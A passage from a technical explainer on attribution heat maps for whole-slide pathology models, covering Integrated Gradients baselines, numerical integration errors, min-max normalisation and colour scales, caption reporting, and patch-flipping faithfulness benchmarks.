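The design of the encoder may also prevent short embeddings. If its last step rescales every vector to a similar length, a patch of fat and a patch of tumour end up about equally far from zero. Researchers could test the argument on their own data by comparing the lengths of embeddings from tissue that does and doesn't affect the prediction. Fine-tuning the encoder on the slide labels would bring the situation closer to that of a text network, but researchers would still need to check the lengths.

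Most pipelines remove bare glass before training, so the pooling model has been trained on neither the embedding of a bare-glass patch nor a vector of zeros. The bare-glass embedding may still seem a more natural way to represent absent tissue, because it is a real output of the encoder and corresponds to the white baseline for pixels.

### Layer normalisation and a jump at the start of the path

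Zero can also cause a numerical problem in models that begin with layer normalisation, a common step in Transformers. This step subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries and divides by their spread:

LN(**h**) = (**h** − μ) / √(σ² + ε).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries, and ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. The figures that follow are derived from this formula, not measured on a slide model.

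At a point α on the path from zero, the mean is αμ and the spread is ασ. The normalised vector always points in its final direction. Its length, as a fraction of the final length, is

*r*(α) = α√(σ² + ε) / √(α²σ² + ε).

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, *r* is 0.69 at α = 0.003 and 0.99 at α = 0.02, the first of 50 even steps. Almost all of the change in *r* happens before the calculation first samples the gradient, and *r* is nearly flat across the other 49 points.

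If the output depends linearly on the normalised vectors, the sum in the 2017 paper recovers only about 3% of the change in output with 50 steps. It would need roughly 3,000 steps to come within 5% of that change, ten times the maximum the paper recommends.

The Gauss–Legendre rule, the default in Captum, avoids most of this error because its points lie close together near both ends of the path. With 50 points, the first is at α = 0.0006, and the rule recovers about 99.6% of the change. But if the spread of the embeddings is 10 instead of 1, the jump happens ten times earlier and the same 50 points recover only about 55%.

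This kind of error can also distort the ranking of patches. With 50 even steps, a patch whose embedding has a spread of 1 keeps about 3% of its correct score, while a patch with a spread of 0.5 keeps about 11%. If their correct scores are equal, their computed scores would differ by a factor of more than three. A completeness check would show that most of the total was missing.

The problem comes only from approximating the integral numerically. If all the patches have the same spread, the exact integral gives the same signed patch scores as applying IG to the normalised vectors. The problem is smaller in models with a linear layer before the normalisation, because that layer's biases give the vector some spread even when the embedding is zero. It does not arise in plain attention pooling, which has no layer normalisation.

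Captum's batching also causes a problem for slide models. Its source code concatenates the scaled copies of the input along the first dimension, which it treats as the number of separate examples. In a table of *K* patches by *D* entries, that dimension is the number of patches. With 10,000 patches and 50 scaled copies, the model would receive a single bag of 500,000 patches at 50 different scales and spread its attention weights over all of them. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues avoided this by setting Captum's internal batch size to the number of patches, so that the model processes one scaled copy of the slide at a time.

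### Contrastive Integrated Gradients

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, makes the most direct challenge to the zero baseline for slides. It argues that a zero vector may have an unintended meaning in the embedding space and may lie outside the model's training data. It also criticises two alternatives. The mean embedding of the dataset is biased towards the most common class, and randomly chosen patches may come from the same class as the slide, which leaves little difference to explain.

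They instead take the baseline from the opposite class. To explain a slide with tumour, they randomly draw an equal number of patches from each of 30 slides without tumour. The map then shows what distinguishes this slide from tumour-free tissue, and both ends of the path consist of real embeddings.

A randomly drawn baseline has the drawback of pairing each patch on the slide with an unrelated one. Two identical tumour patches, each adding 3 to the output, would score 3 and 2 if their baseline patches added 0 and 1. A new random draw would change the scores. A zero or mean baseline gives every patch the same reference vector, so identical patches get identical scores in a model that ignores patch order.

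The team also changes the output that the method explains. Write **z**(*x*) for the vector of logits. The attribution of input *i* is

CIGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂‖**z**(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) − **z**(*x*′)‖² / ∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The attributions add up to the squared distance between the logits for the slide and the logits for the baseline.

With a single logit, the gradient of the squared change in the logit is twice the change so far, multiplied by the ordinary gradient. Points near the baseline therefore get almost no weight, and points where the output has already moved a long way get the most. In a linear model, each score is the IG score multiplied by the total change in the logit. The scores add up to 9 whether the logit rises or falls by 3, but if it falls, each score has the opposite sign to its IG score. A positive score means that the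 patch pushed the output in the direction of its overall change, whether towards tumour or away from it.

With three classes, the method sums the squares for all the logits, so a patch can also score highly by changing the logit of a class the reader isn't interested in. The team then averages the absolute values within each patch, which removes the remaining signs. The map shows where the model responded strongly, but it can't separate evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

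#### The two metrics

The team tested the maps with two metrics of their own, MIL-AIC and MIL-SIC. Both replace a bag of patches from the opposite class, in stages, with patches from the slide, starting with the highest-scoring ones. After each stage, MIL-AIC records whether the model predicts the right class, and MIL-SIC records its confidence in that class. Each metric is the area under its curve, so a map does well if a few of its top patches are enough to change the prediction.

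The 36 stages are spaced very unevenly. Twenty-eight cover every number of patches from 1 to 10, then larger steps up to 500, and the other eight run from 20% to 99% of the slide. On a slide with 10,000 patches, more than three-quarters of the stages therefore concern the top 5% of the map. The metrics suit the search for metastases, where a few patches can decide the label. They give little information about the rest of the map, and the team applied them only to slides with tumour.

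The main tests used two pooling models: CLAM, a widely used attention-based design, and a simpler network with attention pooling. The embeddings came from ResNet-50, an encoder trained on everyday photographs. The table shows MIL-AIC for CLAM, where CIG is the contrastive method.

| Slides | Random scores | Plain gradient | IG | CIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer metastases (Camelyon16) | 0.356 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
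| Kidney, clear cell | 0.276 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Kidney, papillary | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.204 |
| Kidney, chromophobe | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.209 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.312 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | 0.200 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.603 |

The contrastive method came first in all six rows. With the simpler pooling model, its lead on Camelyon16 shrank to almost nothing (0.965 against 0.962 for IG), and another gradient method beat it on lung adenocarcinoma.

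IG was close to random on papillary and chromophobe kidney cancer. Even the contrastive method scored only about 0.2, or a correct prediction at roughly 7 of the 36 stages. The model apparently classified these subtypes correctly only when given a large part of the slide, so no ranking of a few hundred patches could have scored well.

These figures don't test the zero baseline, because every method in the table that needs a baseline used patches from the opposite class. They also don't describe signed patch scores. IG matched the plain gradient almost exactly in every row, probably largely because the scores used absolute values. In attention pooling with a linear head, the gradient for each patch is mainly its attention weight times a vector that all the patches share, so the mean absolute gradient ranks patches by attention weight. IG multiplies each entry by its distance from the baseline,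 but the average distance over many entries is similar for most patches. Signed sums preserve more of what IG adds. IG clearly beat squared gradients in the benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, which used signed sums.

#### Zero, mean and opposite-class baselines compared

The team also compared three baselines on the Camelyon16 tumour slides, using CLAM with two encoders, ResNet-50 and CONCH. Only CONCH was trained on pathology images. The table shows MIL-AIC with its standard deviation across slides.

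| Baseline | ResNet-50 | CONCH |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.944 ± 0.186 | 0.939 ± 0.190 |
| Dataset mean | 0.943 ± 0.186 | 0.939 ± 0.190 |
| Opposite class | 0.950 ± 0.166 | 0.942 ± 0.177 |

The largest difference between baselines is 0.007, while the scores of individual slides vary by about 0.18. Because all three baselines were tested on the same slides, a small difference could still be consistent, but showing this would require a slide-by-slide comparison. The team saw only minor differences between the maps and concluded that zero and mean baselines remain usable, especially since sampling patches from other slides takes extra computation.

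The metric also gives the opposite-class baseline an advantage. The test starts with patches from tumour-free slides and measures which patches from the tumour slide change the prediction. Attribution with an opposite-class baseline measures nearly the same thing, so a lead of less than 0.01 is weak evidence against the zero baseline.

The opposite-class scores in this comparison are identical to those of the contrastive method in the main tests, so the team appears to have changed the baseline while keeping the squared logits. If so, replacing the zero baseline with the opposite class added only 0.006 to the ResNet-50 score. With the opposite-class baseline, replacing the ordinary output with squared logits raised the score from 0.891 to 0.950. Most of the improvement would therefore have come from squaring the logits, which also hides the direction of the evidence.

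All this concerns one task, in which a few patches determine the answer. The baseline could matter more for predicting survival or a gene mutation, where the evidence may be spread across the slide.

### Baselines in current slide studies

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe IG as the most common gradient-based method in research on slide models, though it is still not used often. The earlier studies they list used it to look for prognostic features in kidney cancer, diagnostic features in brain tumours and patterns in three-dimensional tissue samples. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call zero the typical baseline and use it themselves. The Captum software library encourages this choice by using zeros when the user supplies no baseline.

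Some studies don't state their baseline. *An Explainable Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model Integrating Histopathological Microenvironment and EHR Phenotypes* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents WISE-BRCA, a model that predicts from a breast cancer slide whether the patient has inherited a harmful mutation in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*. The paper's formula for IG includes a baseline, but the text doesn't specify it.

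WISE-BRCA uses patches of two sizes from the tumour area, 224 and 512 pixels wide. The CTransPath encoder turns each patch into 768 numbers. To limit computation, the team groups the patches of each size into 30 clusters and draws 60 from each, so one run of the model uses 1,800 patches of each size. For a slide map, they repeat the draw 500 times, apply IG each time and average the results for each patch. Averaging makes the map less dependent on any one draw, but the averaged scores no longer add up to the change in output for any particular bag of patches, because each patch appeared alongside different patches in different runs.

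The team then used the scores to look for biological differences between mutation carriers and non-carriers. They took the 10 highest-scoring patches from each of the 200 carrier slides with the highest predictions, and the 10 lowest-scoring patches from each of the 200 non-carrier slides with the lowest predictions. Software identified the cells in these patches. The carriers' patches had more immune cells and more non-tumour stromal cells, and immune cells were denser in carriers of *BRCA1* mutations than in carriers of *BRCA2* mutations. The non-carriers' patches had larger, more uniform nuclei.

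Yang and colleagues say these findings agree with earlier work on *BRCA* tumours. But the selected patches are those with the strongest evidence for a mutation in one group and the strongest evidence against it in the other. Any feature the model relies on will differ between them, even if it hardly differs between the tumours as a whole.

The selection of patches also depends on the baseline. In a linear model that gives every patch the same weight, replacing zeros with another fixed vector would shift all the scores by the same amount and select the same patches. When attention weights differ, the shift is larger for patches with more weight, which can change the ranking and therefore the set of 4,000 patches that the team analysed.

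## What min-max normalisation does to a patch map

Patch scores become a heat map only when software gives each score a colour, and plotting software usually wants numbers between 0 and 1 for this. Min-max normalisation is the simplest way to produce them. If the lowest patch score on a slide is *s*_min and the highest is *s*_max, each score *s* becomes

*s*′ = (*s* − *s*_min) / (*s*_max − *s*_min).

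The lowest-scoring patch gets 0, the highest gets 1 and the rest fall in between.

Patch scores have the units of the model's output, which may be a logit, a distance from a clinical cut-off or a survival risk. Attention weights average 0.0001 on a slide with 10,000 patches, so on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 almost the whole slide would have the same colour. Min-max normalisation spreads the scores over the full range of colours and lets researchers show different methods side by side. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight slide models this way. The paper's own model scored patches with class logits and the others used attention weights or similar scores, so the raw numbers had no common scale.

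### Three slides with four patches

Suppose three slides have four patches each. Each patch has a signed IG score for the tumour logit, and the model's logit for the zero baseline is 0.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide A, scores | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Slide A, normalised | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Slide B, scores | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
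| Slide B, normalised | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Slide C, scores | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Slide C, normalised | 1 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0 | 1.14 |

On slide A, patch 3 had no net effect on the output, yet its normalised score is 0.2. Patch 4 counted against tumour but gets 0, which most readers would take to mean that nothing important is there. The original zero moves to −*s*_min / (*s*_max − *s*_min), which is 0.2 on slide A and 0.048 on slide C, so no single normalised value always means "irrelevant". On some slides, no patch has an original score near zero. Scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, which all support the diagnosis, become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and so do scores of −2, −3, −4 and −5, which all oppose it.

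Losing the distinction between contradicting and irrelevant areas can matter in practice. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues show a breast cancer slide for which the model predicted a homologous recombination deficiency score just above the clinical cut-off. Their LRP map separated a small area of contradicting evidence from a larger irrelevant area, but the two looked the same on the map from the Single method. Min-max normalisation with a single hue would also make such areas look the same on a signed IG map.

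Normalisation also breaks completeness. Before normalisation, the scores on slide A add up to 2.0, the slide's tumour logit, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The scores on slide B add up to 0.04, a probability of 0.51. The prediction for slide A is fairly confident and the one for slide B is close to even, but the normalised maps are identical. The normalised scores add up to 1.6 on both slides, which doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

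Normalisation also changes the ratios between patches. Patch 1 on slide A contributed four times as much as patch 2, but its normalised score is only 2.5 times as high. A patch at 0.8 is therefore not necessarily twice as important as a patch at 0.4.

Slide C has the same scores as slide A except for patch 1. Patch 1's extreme score compresses the other three into the bottom tenth of the scale, where their colours are hard to tell apart. That score might come from a real metastasis, or from a fold or pen mark. If a technician deleted patch 1 from the map as an artefact without rerunning the model, the remaining normalised scores would become 1, 0.5 and 0. Patch 2 would go from nearly invisible to the brightest patch on the map, although its raw score had not changed.

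Min-max normalisation preserves the order of the patches, so it cannot affect faithfulness tests that remove patches in order of score. It also wouldn't have changed the top and bottom patches that Yang and colleagues picked from each slide for their *BRCA* analysis. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores stay the same too. On slide A, the gap between patches 1 and 2 is three times the gap between patches 2 and 3, both before and after normalisation.

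If the lowest and highest scores appear beside the map, a reader can recover every original score as *s*_min + *s*′ × (*s*_max − *s*_min). For patch 3 on slide A, this gives −0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.

### A brightest patch on every slide

A vivid map is no evidence that the model found anything, because every normalised map has a patch at 1 unless all the scores are equal, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. On a healthy slide, the brightest patch may be an ordinary piece of lymph node that moved the output by a thousandth of a logit. Even an untrained model's random weights produce scores that differ slightly from patch to patch, and normalisation stretches these differences to fill the colour scale. Slide B could easily be such a case.

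A model for three kidney cancer subtypes can produce a map of the same slide for each subtype. If software normalises these maps separately, the map for a subtype that the model gave a very low score looks as intense as the map for the subtype it predicted.

Min-max normalisation can also mislead when a map is assembled from pieces. In an experiment on gene expression, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues divided slides into cutouts of up to 10 by 10 patches, computed attributions for each cutout separately and reassembled the results. Normalising each cutout before reassembly would set its lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, so the finished map would show bright spots at regular intervals even in tissue where the gene was inactive.

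After min-max normalisation, a fixed threshold can also treat the same original score differently on different slides. Li and colleagues tested how well their maps located breast cancer metastases in the Camelyon16 slides. They normalised the patch scores within each slide, chose the threshold that gave the best overlap with the pathologists' outlines on validation slides, and applied it to all test slides. A threshold of 0.3 would mark patches 1 and 2 on slide A but only patch 1 on slide C, although patch 2 has a score of 0.5 before normalisation on both.

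Any threshold up to 1 also marks at least one patch on every tumour-free slide, and about 60% of Camelyon16 slides are tumour-free. This barely affects the study's specificity of 0.999, because one patch is a tiny share of a slide, but it would raise a count of false lesions. If the team counted tumour-free slides and ranked candidate lesions by the normalised scores alone, the average could not fall much below 0.6 false lesions per slide. Their detection summary includes lower rates of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the ranking of candidates needs explaining. Their model had the best overlap score, 0.624 against 0.548 for the next best. Using a separate threshold for each method makes the comparison fairer, but some of the difference could still come from how the rescaling affects each type of score.

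### When rescaling hides the baseline

Min-max normalisation can make the choice of baseline look harmless. Take a linear model with mean pooling, which averages the *K* patch embeddings and applies a weight vector **w**. If the baseline puts the same vector **c** in place of every patch, the IG score of patch *k* is

*s*ₖ = **w** · (**h**ₖ − **c**) / *K*.

With a zero baseline, the score of patch *k* is **w** · **h**ₖ / *K*. Using another vector **c** as the baseline for every patch subtracts **w** · **c** / *K* from every score, including the lowest and highest. This amount cancels in both the numerator and denominator of the normalisation formula, so the map stays the same.

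For slide A, suppose the new baseline lowers every score by 1. The scores become 1.0, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5, and the normalised scores are still 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But the total has gone from 2.0 to −2.0, so the slide looks more like tumour than the zero baseline does but less like tumour than the new one. Patch 2 now counts against the diagnosis instead of for it. A researcher who compared only the normalised maps would conclude that the baseline made no difference.

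The cancellation requires every patch to shift equally, which doesn't happen in attention pooling. Suppose the four patches on slide A have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and these weights are held fixed. If the prediction head gives the new baseline vector a value of 3, each score falls by 3 times the patch's weight. The scores become 0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.8, which normalise to 1, 0.31, 0.38 and 0. Patch 3 now ranks above patch 2. In a real model, the attention weights also change along the path, and the path itself depends on the baseline, so the shifts can be less regular than this.

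Taking absolute values breaks the cancellation even with mean pooling. With the zero baseline, the absolute scores on slide A are 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so patch 1 is the brightest. After the shift of 1, they are 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so patch 4 is the brightest.

The result also does not apply to a baseline of randomly drawn patches, as in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, because each patch has a different reference vector and so a different shift.

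### Other ways to rescale

The table applies the main alternatives to slide A. For the last row, the cohort consists of slides A, B and C.

| Rescaling | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Min-max | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Divide by the largest absolute score | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Absolute values, then min-max | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
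| Clip the top quarter, then min-max | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ranks | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Divide by the cohort's largest absolute score | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Dividing by the largest absolute score is the smallest change that fixes the problem with zero. Irrelevant patches stay at 0, opposing patches stay negative, and patch 1's score is still four times patch 2's. The maps still can't be used to compare slides, since slides A and B get the same map. One extreme patch also still makes all the others look faint.

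Taking absolute values first makes patches 2 and 4 look identical, although one supports the diagnosis and the other opposes it.

Clipping limits the effect of extreme patches. On a slide with four patches, clipping the top quarter lowers patch 1 to the score of patch 2, and slides A and C then have the same map. This makes the detail among the ordinary patches on slide C visible again, but hides the fact that one patch contributed twenty times as much as the next. Real maps use milder limits. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the absolute value of each pixel's summed attributions and caps it at the 99th percentile, so that a few large values don't dominate the colours. On a slide with 10,000 patches, that cap would affect about 100 of them, and a metastasis smaller than that would appear in one flat colour.

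Ranking replaces each score with its position in the order. Slides A, B and C all get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, as does any slide with four different scores. This spreads the colours evenly and protects completely against extreme values, but it discards all information about the scores' size. In the earlier example, one tumour patch out of 10,000 had 94% of the attention weight, and the other 9,999 shared the remaining 6%, about 0.0006% each. If those small weights differ even slightly, ranking spreads them over the whole scale, and a patch at 0.95 looks almost as important as the tumour.

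Using one scale for the whole cohort makes slides comparable. Slide B's scores become 0.004, 0.001, 0 and −0.001, so its map is nearly blank, which fairly reflects how little evidence the model found. But slide C sets the scale, which makes slide A pale as well. Fixing full colour at +2 and −2 can help. Slide A then uses the whole positive range, slide B stays blank, and slide C has one clipped patch that the caption can mention.

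When a model averages its patches, each patch's share gets smaller as the slide gets bigger. If two slides each raise the logit by 2, the average patch score is 0.002 for a slide with 1,000 patches and 0.0002 for one with 10,000. On a common scale, the larger slide would look much paler for no biological reason. Multiplying every score by the number of patches in its slide corrects this, and the change in output then equals the average of the scores on the map instead of their sum.

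For signed IG scores, it is usually best to use a common limit and keep zero at zero. Each model and output needs its own limit, because a logit and a survival risk have no common unit. Even for one output, it's still unclear how far the size of a score can be trusted. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues leave for future work whether scores match each patch's real influence in units such as the deficiency score or survival risk.

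### Colours with and without a midpoint

A sequential colour scale goes from light to dark in one hue and shows only more or less of something. A diverging scale has two hues, often red and blue, that meet at a neutral colour such as white. It suits scores with a meaningful midpoint.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues choose their colours according to whether a score of zero has a meaning. LRP scores have a natural zero, so positive scores are red and negative ones blue. Attention weights and Single scores generally only rank the patches, so their maps use shades of red. The exception is the Single map in the deficiency task, which is also red and blue. The model in that task predicts the distance from the cut-off, so an output of 0 for a single patch is meaningful.

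Signed IG scores also have a natural zero, but the neutral colour has to be placed there deliberately. If software normalises slide A to 0–1 and then applies a diverging colour scale, white falls at 0.5, which corresponds to an original score of 0.75. Patch 2, with a normalised score of 0.4, therefore appears pale blue although it supports the diagnosis. On slide C, white corresponds to 4.75, and every patch except patch 1 is blue. Symmetric limits, such as −2 and +2, fix this by placing white at zero.

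When patches are coloured by rank, white falls at the median, so half of the patches on every slide are red and half are blue, regardless of what the model predicted or how.

### A misread map of bladder cancer

Zheng, Jian and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis Status from Primary Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Histology Slides*, trained an attention-based MIL model to predict from a bladder tumour whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC was 0.811 on internal validation, and 0.762 and 0.746 on patients from two other hospitals. For the heat maps, the team converted the attention scores to percentages, scaled them to run from 0 to 1 and applied a diverging colour scale. They described red areas as high attention, or "positive evidence", and blue areas as low attention, or "negative evidence".

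Blue areas have low attention, which makes them closer to irrelevant than to evidence against metastasis. Strong evidence against metastasis would need a high attention weight and so would appear in red. The rescaling and the colours make it easy to mistake blue for negative evidence, because a 0-to-1 scale with a neutral middle seems to run from "against" to "for", even though the scores never had a sign.

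The study's own figures show the problem with red on a patch map. A pathologist who didn't know the patients' status classified the tissue in the 15 highest-scoring patches from each of 100 slides, half of them from patients with lymph node metastases.

| Main tissue in the patch | Slides with metastases | Slides without metastases |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 45 of 750 | 654 of 750 |
| Stroma (supporting tissue) | 336 of 750 | 16 of 750 |

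On slides without metastases, the red areas were therefore mostly tumour. If the model used that tissue to predict that the cancer had not spread, red marked evidence against metastasis on these slides. "Positive" could instead mean evidence for whatever the model predicted, but blue would still not mark evidence against that prediction.

The comparison of tissue types uses only the highest-ranked patches, so it doesn't depend on the colours. The finding that the model attended to stroma in one group and to tumour in the other therefore still holds, and 241 of the 336 stroma patches were inflamed. The data don't support reading the blue areas as signs of a better outcome.

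### How recent studies describe their rescaling

Slide studies from 2025 and 2026 usually say that they rescaled their scores, but they differ in how much a reader can reconstruct.

Several studies rank patches by attention score. *Predicting Immunotherapy Outcomes in NSCLC Using RNA and Pathology*, a 2025 lung cancer study, converts the scores to percentiles within each slide and shows them on a red and blue scale. It correctly describes blue only as low attention, but the neutral colour marks only the slide's median patch. *Multi-task deep learning integrating pretreatment MRI and whole slide images*, a 2026 study of cancer of the upper throat, also uses percentiles, scaled from 0 to 1. It reports that red areas were often tumour and that blue areas included normal tissue and background.

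*Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, a 2026 liver cancer study, converts attention to percentile ranks and then applies min-max normalisation. The normalisation changes almost nothing, because percentile ranks already run from about 0 to 1. Two pathologists who did not know the outcomes or predictions then judged which tissue the high-attention areas covered. Ranks are adequate for that question about location, but they don't justify the study's description of a score of 1 as the highest contribution to the prediction, because attention is not the same as contribution.

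Other papers do not specify the normalisation method. *An Explainable Multimodal Deep‐Learning Model Using Histopathological Image and Clinical Information*, a 2026 study of colorectal cancer, normalises attention scores "to a range between 0 and 1", and *Predicting MammaPrint Recurrence Risk from Breast Cancer Pathological Images*, from 2025, uses nearly the same words. Both min-max normalisation and ranking fit that description, but patch 2 on slide C would get 0.095 from min-max normalisation and 0.67 from ranking.

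The ambiguity is more serious when normalisation happens inside the calculation. In *HIBRID*, Loeffler, Bando and colleagues (2025) trained a model on colorectal cancer slides to predict how long patients would live without a recurrence. For the heat maps, they averaged gradient times input over each patch's embedding and multiplied the result by the patch's Single score, normalised across the slide. The maps show high-risk areas in red and low-risk areas in blue.

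A patch that strongly lowers the risk might have a gradient-based score of −3 and the lowest Single score on the slide. With min-max normalisation, the patch's weight is 0, so its final score is also 0 and the strongest evidence of low risk disappears from the map. If the normalisation instead subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the weight might be −2, which would make the final score +6 and the patch bright red. The paper's text doesn't give the formula, but a reader could check the team's published code.

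Li and colleagues give the clearest description in this group. They say that they applied min-max normalisation within each slide, and explain in the figure caption that warmer colours mean higher normalised scores within a slide. They also report that they masked patches without tissue and did no smoothing. They omit only the range of the original scores, so a reader can't tell whether the coolest patches on their model's maps counted against tumour or had little effect.

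### What a caption must report

In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to say whether the attributions displayed are signed or absolute, and whether they were normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured. Even their survey's two worked examples, one for a credit model and one for IG on photographs, don't describe the display. Innani and colleagues also ask pathology researchers to report the number of integration steps, and they call for standard reporting templates like those for clinical prediction models.

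The caption for an IG patch map should identify the model output and give its value for both the slide and the baseline. It should also state how the attributions within each embedding were combined, the number of integration steps and the size of the completeness gap. The display should give the lowest and highest scores before rescaling, the rescaling method, whether the scale applies to one slide or a cohort, and the score at the neutral colour. If the map shows attention, the caption should call it attention and avoid "evidence for" and "evidence against".

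A caption for slide A could report all of this in a few lines: "The map shows signed IG patch scores for the tumour logit, which is 2.0 for this slide and 0 for the zero baseline. Each score is a sum over the patch's embedding entries. We used 50 Gauss–Legendre points, and the completeness gap is below 1%. Scores range from −0.5 to 2.0. White marks zero, and red and blue reach full strength at +2 and −2 on all slides. We applied no clipping or smoothing."

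## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Pathologists usually judge a heat map by whether it marks the tissue they would have marked themselves, but a map can do this and still misrepresent the model. Suppose a model calls slides positive because of pen marks. A map that highlights the ink is faithful to the model, but a pathologist will reject it as absurd. If the map highlighted the tumour instead, the pathologist might accept it and miss the fault. Faithfulness to the model and agreement with a pathologist therefore need separate tests.

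A faithfulness test doesn't require expert-drawn outlines or an accurate model. In their benchmark, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used the same tests on maps from models that detected metastases, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00, and from models that predicted *TP53* mutations, with AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.71. They also compared maps with measured gene activity, which tests agreement with biology rather than faithfulness to the model.

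A faithful map can also give weight to features that are not associated with the disease. Suppose feature A measures how dark the nuclei are, which depends on both tumour and staining, and feature B measures staining alone. A model that computes A − B corrects for the stain. B is not associated with tumour, but the output depends on it, so IG gives it part of the attribution. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises IG, LRP and SHAP for giving importance to such variables, and lists pixel flipping, the pixel version of the main faithfulness test, among the methods with the same fault. The attribution to B describes the model correctly, but a reader would be wrong to take it as evidence that B is a sign of disease.

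### Patch flipping

Patch flipping removes patches in order of their scores and records how the prediction changes. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues sort a slide's patches from highest to lowest score and divide them into 100 equal groups. They remove one group at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and record the model's output on the remaining patches after each removal until none are left. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

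The team then restores all the patches and repeats the procedure from the lowest-scoring group upwards. This removes the evidence against the prediction first, so the output should stay high, or even rise, until the last few groups are removed.

Write *X*ₘ for the patches that remain after *m* removals. The area under each curve is

AUPC = (1/100) Σₘ *f*(*X*ₘ), with *m* running from 0 to 100,

and the faithfulness score is the area between the curves, which the benchmark calls the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

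SRG = AUPC(lowest first) − AUPC(highest first).

A higher value is better. Random scores average about zero, and reversing a map's order flips the sign of its value. Both curves start with the full slide and end with the array of zeros that stands for an empty bag. The model's outputs at these shared endpoints cancel in the subtraction, so its response to zeros does not affect the result.

For example, a model with plain attention pooling might give a slide's three patches, P, Q and R, attention weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. On their own, the patches would give outputs of 2, 4 and 0, so the slide's output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.4. LRP holds the attention weights fixed, so it scores the patches 1.0, 0.4 and 0. The Single method scores them 2, 4 and 0. When a patch is removed from the bag, the remaining weights grow so that they again sum to 1. The table shows the output after each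 removal, assuming that the model outputs 0 for an empty bag.

| Patches removed | LRP, highest first | LRP, lowest first | Single, highest first | Single, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One | 0.8 | 2.33 | 1.11 | 2.33 |
| Two | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three removals instead of 100, the area between the curves is 1.18 for LRP and 1.74 for Single. Single scores higher because it keeps Q until last, and Q on its own gives an output of 4. Yet P contributed more than twice as much as Q to the prediction for the whole slide. A map's patch-flipping score therefore depends partly on how well the map predicts the model's behaviour on ever smaller bags, which is different from dividing up the original prediction.

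The result also depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 give the same result as scores of 100, 99 and −5. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so patch flipping can't show whether a patch with a score of zero is irrelevant. The order within each group has no effect either. On a slide with 10,000 patches, a group holds 100, so a metastasis of 60 patches can be removed in a single step.

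### The 2026 benchmark

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues applied this test to ten prediction tasks. Four were classification tasks: metastases in lymph nodes, lung cancer subtype, HPV infection and *TP53* mutation. Two regression tasks predicted the activity of the gene *AURKA* and the homologous recombination deficiency score. The other four tasks predicted survival in cancers of the breast, brain, kidney and bowel. For each task, the team trained attention-based, Transformer-based and Mamba-based models on embeddings from two encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, giving 60 combinations of task, model type and encoder.

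They compared six methods: Single, LRP, IG with a zero baseline, gradient times input, attention and squared gradients. They also included random scores as a seventh. On every test slide, they ranked the seven from 1 for the largest area between a method's curves to 7 for the smallest. Ranks make the tasks comparable, because the area is in the units of each model's output.

| Method | Mean rank over all settings |
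|---|---|
| Single | 1.8 |
| LRP | 2.1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 2.8 |
| Gradient times input, attention and squared gradients | 4.4 to 5.9 |

The seven ranks add up to 28, so random scores must have had an average rank between about 5 and 6.6. At least one method in the bottom row was therefore close to chance or below it. The team's measure of effect size also showed Single, LRP and IG beating the other methods by a strong margin, and it put random scores in the same group as attention, gradient times input and squared gradients.

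With a zero baseline, IG differs from gradient times input only in averaging the gradient along the path. IG's better rank is therefore good evidence that the averaging is worth the extra computation in these models. With plain attention pooling, gradient times input came closer to the leading methods.

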